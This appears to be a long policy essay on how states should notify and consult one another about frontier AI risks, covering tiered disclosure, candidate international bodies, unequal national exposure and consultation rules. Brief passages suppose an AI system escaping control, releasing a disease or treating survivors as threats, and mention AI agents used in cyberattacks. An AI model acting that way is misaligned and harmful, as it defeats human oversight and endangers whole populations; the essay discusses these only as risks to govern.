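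Abuse is harder to prevent because the state of origin decides what to remove, and a government that receives an edited assessment can hardly prove that the missing pages were harmless to share. It could eventually ask for a fact-finding commission, but by then the system would probably be in use.

Tiered disclosure would reduce the problem by giving each recipient only the information it can use:

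| Recipient | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| Every state | The type of danger, its possible scale, the planned date, the precautions and a contact |
| Vetted experts from several countries | The full assessment, the tests and their results |
| Organisations that can repair a particular weakness | The technical details of that weakness |

Software security already has a way to report flaws without publishing all the details. Anthropic reported flaws to the software's maintainers and published technical details of some that they had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once the document is public, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it has not been changed. A state of origin could similarly lodge a hash of its full assessment with an international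 body on the day it sent notice. If a disaster followed, other states could demand the assessment and use the hash to verify what the government had known at the time.

Agreeing on who may see the middle tier takes time, even between friendly parties. After Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the two sides had to negotiate a framework for "secure access", according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. One European concern was how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported. Talks about admitting Chinese experts to an American assessment, or American experts to a Chinese one, would be far harder.

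Tiered disclosure addresses concerns about misuse better than concerns about competition. If a company is secretly training a system far ahead of its rivals', even a one-page notice reveals that the system exists, which may invite theft or speed up a race. Mythos was an easier case because Anthropic had announced the model publicly, so a notice to every state with the same facts would have revealed nothing new. For a secret system, the state of origin can at best limit these risks by keeping the universal notice short. But other states also have the least chance of discovering the most secret projects without notice.

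### The candidates

A body that receives notice of frontier AI risks would have to reach every state, understand a technical assessment and protect its contents. None of the existing candidates can do all three.

| Body | Purpose | Members | Technical capacity | Ability to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarise research on AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | High, but no right to test systems | Untested, since it works towards public reports |
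| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion | Open to all UN members | None of its own | Poor |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Develop methods of testing | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | High, but uneven | Some members already run confidential tests |
| UN Security Council | Peace and security | 15 states, five with a veto | None of its own | Can meet in private, but with rivals present |
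| New agency | Whatever its treaty provides | States that join | Would need building | Would depend on its rules and staff |

The UN scientific panel could help governments agree on what counts as evidence of danger, but its mandate is to summarise research on non-military uses of AI, and it cannot demand a company's test results. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it is unlikely to volunteer secrets to them. The Global Dialogue has the membership needed to notify all states, but it is a periodic conference with no staff on duty to receive an urgent message.

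The institutes have the expertise that the UN bodies lack. In the weeks before the Fable 5 launch, the British institute and the US government both helped Anthropic look for ways to bypass the model's safeguards. But the institutes' network has limited membership. Kenya was its only African founder, and a government in South America or the Gulf would have to trust an assessment by institutes in which it had no part. The institutes also depend on companies' goodwill for much of their access, which a company could withdraw after an unfavourable report.

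The Security Council has the strongest powers, since it can order states to act when it finds a threat to the peace. Any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to its attention, and no state can veto this. But the five permanent members (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) can each veto action against themselves. The Council is better suited to emergencies, such as a system that has escaped control, than to receiving regular notice of training runs.

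A new agency could combine these functions. Chesterman has proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the IAEA. Its founding treaty could require prompt notice to every state and give cleared inspectors access to assessments. The treaty could adopt the immediate triggers that Gomez and Machado propose for emergencies, and require notice before training above a threshold of computing power and capability like the one in ICT4Peace's proposal. Anthropic has suggested a more modest independent third-party body to bring together companies and public institutions for large cybersecurity projects. That might be quicker to set up, but the body would be poorly placed to judge whether companies have disclosed enough, because its members would include the companies under review.

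Treaties also take time. The IAEA was created in July 1957, nearly four years after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, while frontier AI models now succeed one another within months. Until a new agency exists, the most practical arrangement would be for the state of origin to send a short notice to the UN Secretary-General for circulation to every government, much as launching states should do when a nuclear-powered satellite malfunctions. The state would give the full assessment to experts from several safety institutes and others nominated by governments outside the network. A willing state of origin could try this without a treaty. The arrangement would not by itself provide for consultation, and governments would still have to agree on who could see the confidential assessment.

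## In what ways are states unequally exposed to AI catastrophe?

A notice from the UN Secretary-General would give every government the same information, but their countries would not be equally exposed. If the AI system could attack computer networks, a country that runs its hospitals and banks online would have more to lose than one that still keeps paper records. But the country with paper records may also have fewer engineers, and so take longer to recover from any damage.

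### The parts of exposure

Exposure has five parts that an assessor can examine separately:

- *Chance*: how likely the harm is to reach the country.
- *Severity*: how much the country would lose at first if it did.
- *Resilience*: how well the country could prevent the harm or recover from it.
- *Benefit*: what the country gains from the AI system, for example in income, medicine or military strength.
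- *Influence*: whether its government can make the developer change course.

Under the ILC Articles, a state counts as affected if there is a risk of harm in its territory, regardless of what it gains from the project or whether it can influence the developer. Two affected states may therefore have little in common beyond that risk.

Anyone who ranks states by exposure has to combine these parts, and the order depends on how they do it. Suppose two countries face the same AI-driven cyberattack (the numbers are invented):

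| | Digitised country | Less digitised country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being hit | 20% | 5% |
| Share of essential services lost | 30% | 10% |
| Time to restore them | 7 days | 60 days |
| Loss if hit | 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 days of services | 0.1 × 60 = 6 days of services |
| Expected loss | 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.42 days | 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 days |

The digitised country has the larger expected loss, but a successful attack would hurt the other country almost three times as much. Benefit and influence do not fit into this calculation. A government that can make the developer add safeguards may be able to reduce every number in its column, but nobody can say how many days without electricity that influence is worth.

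### Cyberattacks

National defences are hard to compare. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), from the UN agency for digital technologies, sorts countries into tiers using data that each country's own contacts collect on its commitments, such as laws and strategies. It shows what governments have set up, not whether those measures would stop an attack. Japan and South Korea were among the 46 countries in the top tier. Yet in December 2025 Japan's cyber chief said the country still lagged behind the United States and Europe, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Cyber Chief Warns Nation Still Behind on Cybersecurity* (2025).

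In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 84 per cent of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa were confident that their country could protect its critical infrastructure, compared with 13 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. Such surveys record opinions, and people whose country has never suffered a serious attack may be too confident.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 gives better evidence of who is being harmed. Companies in Japan reported 830 breaches in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), compared with 303 in all of September. Many of the year's breaches probably involved AI. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that these figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher.

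In *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026), Kim Seung-joo, a security specialist at Korea University, says Japan and South Korea are prime targets for cyberattacks because their economies are so digitised and have so many wealthy companies. Digitisation also made the attacks more damaging. An attack on one Japanese cloud provider disabled services for 495 companies and municipalities, and a frozen food distributor had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners. An intrusion at another supplier affected nearly 800 organisations, including at least 111 municipalities that relied on its disaster alert systems.

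Most of those attackers wanted money, but spies choose their victims differently. From 17 October, a group that the security firm CrowdStrike links to the Chinese state used AI agents against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East (The Hacker News, *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide*, 2026). *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the group reached all its targets, in at least 14 countries, within eleven days. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of only nine of the targets, but concluded that the AI agents let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled manually. If that is right, countries that used to be too unimportant to attack are becoming more likely targets.

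The available counts also depend on who is counting. According to Microsoft (2025), the United States accounted for 24.8 per cent of the cyber threats that affected the company's customers in the first half of 2025, Israel for 3.5 per cent and India for 2.3 per cent. Relative to population, Israel's share was nearly five times the American share, which was more than 40 times India's. But a country where few organisations buy Microsoft's products will look safer than it is. Japan's numbers are high partly because Japanese companies must report breaches within days, and a government without such a rule may not know its country's total. Governments also withhold some facts. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI's December warning of AI-enabled attacks worldwide did not specify which American agencies the attackers had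 targeted.

Rich and highly digitised countries are probably the most likely to be hit, and they may lose the most in the first few days. They should also find it easier to recover, since they have more engineers and money. Small island developing states lag in adopting cybersecurity, according to ITU's *Key Insights*. Poorer countries cannot count on being offline to protect them for much longer, because ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026) found that countries in every region and income group had moved closer to universal connectivity.

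None of the autumn attacks came close to a global catastrophe, and they may be a poor guide to one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An AI system that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system would not depend on its victims having poor security. Nobody knows which countries could keep their water and electricity running if such a system attacked them.

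### Engineered pathogens

Health systems are easier to measure than cyber defences, but the measures have a mixed record of predicting how countries fare in an outbreak. The best-known measure, the Global Health Security Index, scores 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In October 2019, shortly before Covid-19 appeared, it ranked the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. More than a million Americans later died of the disease. New Zealand closed its borders and had almost no excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in the first two years.

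Two countries are too few to judge the index by, but it also did poorly in a broader comparison. In a 2022 study of 177 countries and territories in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or death rates among the infected. People's trust in their government and in each other was a better predictor of low infection rates. Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion a year later in *BMJ Global Health*. After adjusting for under-reported deaths and the age of each population, they found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Unadjusted figures make poor countries' responses look better than they were, because these countries have younger populations and often record deaths incompletely.

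Health capacity probably does protect people, but much less reliably than an index ranking suggests. An engineered disease could make that protection even less reliable, and the index cannot account for a disease that does not exist yet. Covid-19 mostly killed the old, which put ageing rich countries at a disadvantage, but somebody might design a pathogen that killed young adults or resisted existing drugs.

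Some differences would matter for almost any contagious disease. It would probably reach rich countries early because they have more international flights. A country that cannot make vaccines would probably wait longer for them. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccines came into use, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Remote islands can close their borders, but only if they can feed themselves and do without imported medicine for long enough. A government would therefore learn more about its exposure from its flight connections, food stocks and vaccine contracts than from its place in the index.

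### Concentration of power

If a few people used AI to dominate everyone else, a country's fate would depend mainly on its influence over them and its share in the benefits. Computing power is a rough guide to both, because training a frontier system requires so much of it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the shares are uncertain. In the same year, researchers at the University of Oxford found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese.

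These figures measure who could build the most powerful systems. Whether anyone will use those systems to dominate others is a matter of judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm from the centralisation of power within five years above 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. But the study's examples of catastrophic harm included a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which is far less severe than permanent domination. The experts also judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be among the most responsible for dealing with the risks.

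Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes AI as "developed by a few but deployed to many". In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke points out that most governments have little insight into, or influence over, how developers build these systems.

No one knows how far the other countries would share in the benefits. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a best case for the Global South in which advanced AI gives people access to knowledge and essential services wherever they live. In its worst case, AI makes already marginalised people "functionally irrelevant" to the global economy and its institutions. A poor country could have both more to gain and more to lose from frontier AI than a rich one, so its government might reasonably want the project to continue under better conditions.

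National figures also don't show who holds power inside a country. If an American company or faction used AI to seize control of the United States, most Americans would have no more say than people in other countries, despite their country's share of the world's computing power, and they might lose their freedom first.

### Loss of control and extinction

Most of these differences disappear in the case of human extinction. Extinction is a single event, so its probability is the same for every country, and no country would recover from it. The United States would lose more than 30,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but each would lose its whole population. Better hospitals or computer defences in one country might lower the probability that an AI system could cause extinction, but they would lower it for every country.

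By definition, all states face the same chance of extinction, the same severity and the same impossibility of recovery. Their stake in the outcome is therefore more equal than in any other case, but their control over it is perhaps the most unequal. A state of origin can stop the project, whereas Tuvalu can only ask it to. The state of origin also collects most of the profits in the meantime.

The argument does not apply to a disaster that leaves survivors. In 2020, Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, ranked island nations as possible refuges from an extreme pandemic and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. Those countries might survive if an AI system released a disease and did nothing more. Distance would protect them less from a system that kept running and treated the survivors as a threat. Nobody knows how likely either case is, so the most one can say is that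 states' exposure to loss of control is "close to equal", and only for the very worst outcomes.

Exposure would also be uneven in milder cases. Tran warns that errors in automated logistics, financial trading or critical infrastructure could spread worldwide. Countries that relied more on AI for this work would probably suffer first. Countries that import most of their food and fuel could also suffer badly, even if they had adopted little AI.

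### Dependent states, host states and rivals

Small states that rely on foreign AI services can be exposed even when most of these measurements make them look safe. They have few data centres to attack and few wealthy companies to rob, but a small government might run its tax office, clinics and port on one foreign company's model. A fault or a decision abroad could then disable all of them at once. Foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, when an American order led the company to cut it off. Tran considers states that adopt other countries' AI especially vulnerable because many cannot audit the systems they use. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that rules based on computing power can increase this dependence by discouraging local developers. There is no good international data on how many essential services depend on a single AI provider, so the size of this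 group is unknown.

States that host data centres for foreign developers face different risks. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The host gains investment and perhaps some influence, since it can regulate the site or cut off its electricity. But it may also become a military target in someone else's conflict, and because it could count as a state of origin, it might also have to notify other countries.

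Rival AI powers have the most reason to fear each other, although having the most computers and the best engineers may help protect them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a state which saw a rival close to AI dominance would try to sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. There is no record to test this prediction against. If it is right, an American project exposes both China and the United States to the risk of a war over it. Dangers could also combine, and an assessor who examined each one separately could miss the combined risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime launching an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

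Taiwan may be the easiest place to overlook. It makes most of the world's most advanced chips, which gives both AI powers an interest in controlling it or denying it to the other. In August 2026, it reported that attackers had used AI agents against its government's systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Taiwan Reports AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Government Networks*). But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and it has no seat at the United Nations, so a notice the Secretary-General sent only to UN members would not reach it.

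## How should unequal exposure shape consultation?

A state of origin that notifies every government may receive requests for talks from dozens of them. Affected states have no veto, so these talks are their main chance to change the project, but the state of origin has limited time for them. Existing law requires it to balance its interests against theirs, but has no rule for dividing its attention between a country that might lose electricity for a day and one that might not recover for months.

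### Balancing interests under Article 10

Article 10 of the ILC Articles lists six factors for finding the equitable balance of interests that Article 9 requires:

| Factor in Article 10 | How it might apply to frontier AI |
|---|---|
| (a) The degree of risk, and the means of preventing, reducing or repairing the harm | Better security could reduce the risk of a cyberattack, but nobody could repair extinction |
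| (b) The activity's advantages for the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the affected state | Income and new medicines on one side, disabled hospitals on the other |
| (c) The risk to the environment, and the means of preventing or reversing the damage | Relevant if, for example, a system could sabotage chemical plants |
| (d) How far each side is prepared to pay for prevention | An affected state could offer to fund extra tests |
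| (e) Whether the activity would remain viable, and whether there is an alternative | The developer could train a less capable system or keep it off the internet |
| (f) The standards the affected state applies to similar activities, and comparable international standards | A rival AI power with weak rules could not easily demand strict ones |

The International Law Commission assigns no priority or weight to the factors in Article 10, because a factor that is decisive in one case may be irrelevant in another. States can also add their own factors. A small country with no backup for a foreign AI service could ask the state of origin to take that into account, even though Article 10 does not mention vulnerability.

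Article 10 mainly compares the state of origin with one affected state. The Commission cites the *Donauversinkung* case, a 1927 German decision in a dispute between Württemberg and Prussia on one side and Baden on the other over the waters of the Danube. The court held that it had to weigh the injury to one side against the advantage gained by the other. This comparison helps when one government objects to a project. If fifty object, the state of origin can compare its own gain with each country's possible loss, but Article 10 provides no method for ranking the fifty.

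Two of the factors could favour the states that need the least help. Under factor (d), the Commission starts from the principle that the operator or the state of origin pays for prevention, and an affected state contributes when it wants more protection than it is owed. Only a rich government could pay for tests on the software its banks use. Under factor (f), a state should not usually demand much stricter precautions abroad than it takes at home, but a country with no AI industry may have no AI safety standards to point to. The Commission answers that such a country can rely on international standards, and that a highly developed state of origin may have to apply its own stricter rules anyway.

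The state of origin must be willing to change its plans, however it divides its time among the states it consults. The Commission borrows a test from the ICJ's 1969 judgment on maritime boundaries, *North Sea Continental Shelf*, under which talks are not meaningful if one side insists on its position "without contemplating any modification of it". A government that had already promised the developer a starting date would fail this test, no matter how many states it met.

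### Specially affected states in the climate opinion

When the UN General Assembly requested the ICJ's climate opinion, it asked specifically about states, such as small islands, that are "specially affected" by climate change or "particularly vulnerable" to it. The court replied in paragraph 109 that the rules on state responsibility do not vary with an injured state's category or status, and that these states are in principle entitled to "the same remedies as other injured States".

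Paragraph 443, which appears in IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026), is compatible with the paragraph just discussed, although it names specially affected states alongside injured ones when it limits claims for reparation. Being specially affected can make a state an injured state. An injured state's greater vulnerability does not entitle it to a different kind of remedy, though it may receive more compensation if it has suffered more damage.

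The Court recognised in paragraph 110 that small island states have suffered more than others and are likely to go on doing so. It added that the loss of their maritime zones and the threat to their existence were matters for the primary rules on states' conduct, not for the rules on remedies. Papadaki takes this to mean that the greater threat to vulnerable states in general is a matter for the primary rules. The Court's wording is narrower, as it refers to sea-level rise and its effects on territory and statehood.

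The distinction helps exposed states because the duty to consult is a primary rule, so paragraph 109 does not stop a state of origin from consulting them more fully. Paragraph 304 offers some support for doing so, since it requires states to take account of "the situation of other States" when they interpret and carry out their substantive duties to prevent environmental harm. But the Court was discussing substantive duties on climate change, not consultation, so a lawyer could use the paragraph only by analogy.

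Judge Yusuf objected to the Court's description of climate change as a consequence of the activities of all states. In an extract printed in *Vanuatu takes the stage* (2025), he recalled Anatole France's remark that the law, "in its majestic equality", forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. He thought the Court's description unfair to Burkina Faso and Tuvalu, whose emissions are negligible compared with Germany's.

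Yusuf's point applies even more clearly to frontier AI, since most countries do nothing to create the danger. But he was mainly concerned with who causes harm, so his argument supports heavier duties for states of origin more directly than it supports a ranking of the states at risk.

The climate proceedings also show that a hearing can achieve little. IGSD counts 91 written statements, 62 written comments, and oral statements from at least 96 states and 11 international organisations. More than 45 African states made submissions, yet Verfassungsblog's *Looking for an African Perspective on the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (2025) found no substantial mention of Africa in the opinion. A state of origin could likewise listen to everyone and ignore most of them unless it had to respond to their points.

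### "Potentially most affected States" at sea

Article 32 of the BBNJ agreement, which lets every state comment on an activity planned on the high seas, includes a duty to answer. It also requires particular attention to "potentially most affected States". To identify them, the planning state considers the nature of the activity and its possible effects on the marine environment. It must include:

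- coastal states, if there is reason to believe that the activity may affect the exercise of their sovereign rights over natural resources; and
- states that carry out human activities in the area, including economic ones, if there is reason to believe that the planned activity may affect them.

Suppose a company wants to build a large fish farm on the high seas. A coastal state whose fish might catch a disease from the farm would meet the first criterion. A distant country whose boats work in the same waters would meet the second. A landlocked country with no fishing fleet would meet neither, but could still send comments. A state need not prove that harm is coming, because the criteria require only a reasonable belief that it may be affected.

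The planning state must give particular regard to comments about effects inside national jurisdiction, answer them in writing where appropriate, and publish the comments with its responses. No state gets a vote, including those that meet the criteria. The agreement is stricter about areas of high seas completely surrounded by national waters. There the planning state must approach the surrounding states itself and, where appropriate, revise the project in light of their views.

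The BBNJ criteria depend on location, so they would need adapting for AI. Officials could ask which countries run essential services on the system or on software it could attack, and which host the computers it will use, rather than which countries fish nearby. Like the original criteria, these questions concern a factual connection to the project, so an official could answer them without calculating how likely each country is to suffer a catastrophe.

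### Does being affected give a state the right to a say?

Democratic theorists have debated a similar problem. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle could be used to decide who belongs in an electorate without relying on borders, which often result from conquest or accident. Its appeal is obvious when one country's AI project could kill people in another.

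Robert Goodin (2007) argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that the all-affected-interests principle includes far more people than it first appears to. Suppose a country votes on whether to dam a river. The people downstream are affected only if the proposal passes, and whether it passes depends on who can vote. Officials therefore cannot base the electoral roll on the decision's actual effects, because they need the roll before the vote.

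Goodin concluded that everyone whom the decision might affect, under any option voters might choose, must have a vote. Since voters can also change the agenda, this includes everyone who might be affected by an option voters could have added. Almost everyone would then have a claim to vote on almost everything. Goodin did not think this refuted the principle. He suggested that if a worldwide electorate is impractical, the next best course is to limit what each country may do to outsiders or make it compensate them. The duty of prevention is one such limit.

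For most government decisions, Goodin's conclusion seems excessive because the effects on distant people are tiny. International law avoids this problem by covering only states at risk of *significant* harm. But that threshold excludes almost no states if the danger is an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can stop.

Being affected by a decision may not be enough to give a state a right to be consulted. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. The suitors have no right to the outcome they want. A rival AI power that would only lose customers to a better system is in a similar position. But a country whose people might die has a claim that the duty of prevention already protects.

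If nearly everyone has a claim to be heard, we still have to decide how much influence each should have. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On their view, one person, one vote is right only when everyone's stakes are roughly equal.

Suppose a project would benefit two states by 2 units each and harm another state by 10. If each state has one vote and votes in its own interest, the project wins by two votes to one, although it does more harm than good (2 + 2 − 10 = −6). If each state has one vote per unit it stands to gain or lose, the project loses by 10 votes to 4.

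This holds for any number of voters. Let u(A) and u(B) be what a voter would get from options A and B, and give each voter a weight equal to the size of the difference between them. If all voters choose the option that is better for them, then:

weighted votes for A − weighted votes for B = total of all u(A) − total of all u(B)

Option A therefore wins exactly when it produces the larger total benefit. The result depends on having only two options, voters who know their own interests, and a way to measure all the stakes on one scale.

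That last condition is the hardest to meet for frontier AI. Exposure has several parts, and states rank differently depending on how an assessor combines them. A state of origin that measures exposure itself can give the least weight to its strongest critics, while governments that measure their own exposure have an incentive to exaggerate it. A country could also lose influence by strengthening its hospitals and computer defences, because it would then be less exposed.

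Proportionality also conflicts with the legal equality of states. The UN Charter is based on their sovereign equality, and Tuvalu has the same vote as India in the General Assembly. States sometimes accept unequal votes by treaty, as they did at the International Monetary Fund. Voting power there depends largely on financial quotas, so the countries with the most votes are rich or large, not those most exposed to a financial crisis. But no state has agreed to be heard less about AI because an assessor considers it relatively safe.

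Weighting by stakes also might not help small countries. Brighouse and Fleurbaey were writing about influence in proportion to individuals' stakes. If each person has the same stake in avoiding extinction, India should have more than 100,000 times as much influence as Tuvalu because its population is that many times larger. A government that wants vulnerable islands to count for more has to choose between comparing losses per person and per country, and proportionality alone doesn't determine which comparison is right.

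### Three ways to consult the same states

An invented case shows how much depends on these choices. A state of origin plans a training run and notifies every government. Three ask for consultations:

- *The island* runs its clinics, tax office and port on a model from the company that will train the new system. It wants a backup and early warning of any shutdown.
- *The host* has a data centre that will run the finished system for foreign customers. It wants protection against sabotage and the power to switch the system off.
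- *The rival* is developing frontier AI itself. It fears that the system will help the other side's armed forces, and would also like to know how it works.

The state of origin has one team of officials and engineers, who can hold 30 hours of talks a week. It sets aside two weeks, or 60 hours. Its assessors estimate what each country would suffer from a large AI-driven cyberattack:

| | Island | Host | Rival |
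|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Chance of serious harm | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Share of essential services lost | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Time to restore them | 20 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Expected loss per person | 0.32 weeks of services | 0.04 weeks | 0.04 weeks |
| Expected loss for the whole population | 32,000 person-weeks | 400,000 person-weeks | 40 million person-weeks |

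**Equal consultation** gives each government 20 hours on any subject. This respects the equality of states and requires no estimates of exposure. But the island has only four officials who understand computers, and they may run out of questions after a day. The rival can send fifty specialists and use all 20 hours to ask about training methods.

The rule also becomes impractical as more states ask for talks. If all 190 wanted 20 hours each, the team would need 3,800 hours, or nearly two and a half years. If the state of origin kept to 60 hours in total, each government would get 19 minutes.

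**Consultation weighted by exposure** divides the same 60 hours according to expected loss, which can be correctly calculated per person or across whole populations from the same estimates. Per person, the island accounts for 80 per cent of the total and gets 48 hours, while the host and the rival get six each. Across whole populations, the rival gets more than 59 hours, the host about 36 minutes and the island less than three minutes.

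A state can also gain time by exaggerating its risk. Under the per-person measure, if the rival persuades the assessors that its chance of harm is 8 per cent instead of 4, its time rises from six hours to about 11, with most of the extra hours taken from the island. The assessors would have trouble checking the claim, because the rival keeps the details of its defences secret. The governments might also spend months arguing over the estimates before any talks began. The table also covers only a cyberattack. For extinction, the loss per person would be the same everywhere, so the per-person measure would again give each state 20 hours.

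Consultation would have two tiers, one for concerns that all states share and one for concerns that only some have. In the first eight weeks, every government could comment in writing on the risk and the proposed precautions, and groups of states could question the team in joint sessions totaling 24 hours. Over the next four weeks, the team would use the other 36 hours for private talks with states that had documented a particular connection to the project. It would then have four weeks to publish its answers and decide, bringing the whole process to 16 weeks.

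The island would qualify for private talks on backup services, and the host for private talks on site security. The rival would have a harder case, because wishing to learn about the system would not qualify it. It would qualify if it had a documented fear that either side might mistake a malfunction for an attack. Its talks could then cover emergency contacts and warning procedures without covering training methods. If all three states qualified, each would get 12 hours.

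This arrangement is weakest at the boundary between the tiers. Every government would like private talks, and if 36 qualified, each would get one hour. The state of origin would also have a reason to exclude awkward governments. An independent panel could review refusals, but it would need to do so within days.

| Rule | Who is heard | On what | Time needed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Every state that asks, for the same time | Anything | 2 weeks for three states, over 2 years for 190 | Gives most to states with the staff to use it, and cannot cope with large numbers |
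| Weighted by exposure | Every state that asks, in proportion to its expected loss | Anything | 2 weeks of talks, after what could be months of disputes over estimates | The choice of measure decides the result, and exaggeration pays |
| Two tiers | Every state in writing and joint sessions, some in private | Shared risks first, then particular ones | 16 weeks | States will dispute who qualifies for private talks |

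The two-tier rule is the best of the three for a risk that could reach everyone. All states have a similar stake in avoiding extinction, so the first tier treats them alike on that subject. The second tier allows for unequal exposure to lesser disasters, but officials only have to decide whether a particular connection exists, which is much easier than deciding whether the island has eight times as much to lose as the host. Governments have already negotiated a similar rule for another shared danger in Article 32 of the BBNJ agreement.

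### Making consultation workable

Regional representatives would make the joint sessions manageable. If 190 states formed 12 groups of about 16, each group could have two of the 24 hours. Small island states showed that such co-operation is possible when a commission of them asked the law of the sea tribunal for its climate opinion.

States in the same region may have little in common. A single Asia-Pacific group could contain Tuvalu, Japan and China, and one representative could hardly speak for all three. Governments should be free to form groups based on how they are exposed to AI risk instead, such as a group of countries that depend on foreign AI services.

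A representative also needs a clear mandate. Verfassungsblog points out that none of the ICJ's three African judges directly addressed the needs or demands of African countries in their separate opinions on climate change. Judges are independent and had no duty to do so, but their opinions show that a person from a region doesn't necessarily speak for it. A group's representative should have to report minority views, and any member should be able to send its own comments.

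Technical help would do more for the island than extra hours of talks, because a government that cannot evaluate a notice will not know what to ask for. In the climate opinion, the ICJ held that states need to pursue technical co-operation and share knowledge, partly because their ability to prevent harm depends on it. The BBNJ agreement provides for a roster of experts to help states with limited capacity, but that help is for activities under those states' own jurisdiction. For AI, the help would have to go to the states that receive the notices.

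The experts should not work for the developer or the state of origin, though the state of origin could pay them through a common fund. The International Law Commission links the sharing of prevention costs to the polluter-pays principle, under which polluters should pay to control their pollution. The Commission concedes that states dispute how the principle applies to duties of prevention, and advice for a foreign government may not count as a prevention cost. But a few experts' salaries would be small beside the cost of training a frontier system, and their advice would lead to more useful objections.

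*Fixed time limits* protect the state of origin from governments that want to delay a competitor. Article 9 already requires the parties to agree on a reasonable time frame when consultations begin, and the tribunal in *Lake Lanoux* recognised that an affected state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith. A common timetable is more practical with 190 participants, because separate agreements on timing would take months. Under Article 8 an affected state has up to six months to respond, so states would have to agree to the eight-week deadline in the example.

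A short deadline is hardest on small governments. The response period should start only when a state has a notice it can use, in a language its officials read, and access to an expert if it has asked for one. A single extension of a few weeks would help a government dealing with a hurricane or an election, without letting a rival stall indefinitely. A state that missed the deadline could still ask for talks later under Article 9, for example if tests halfway through training revealed a new danger to its hospitals.
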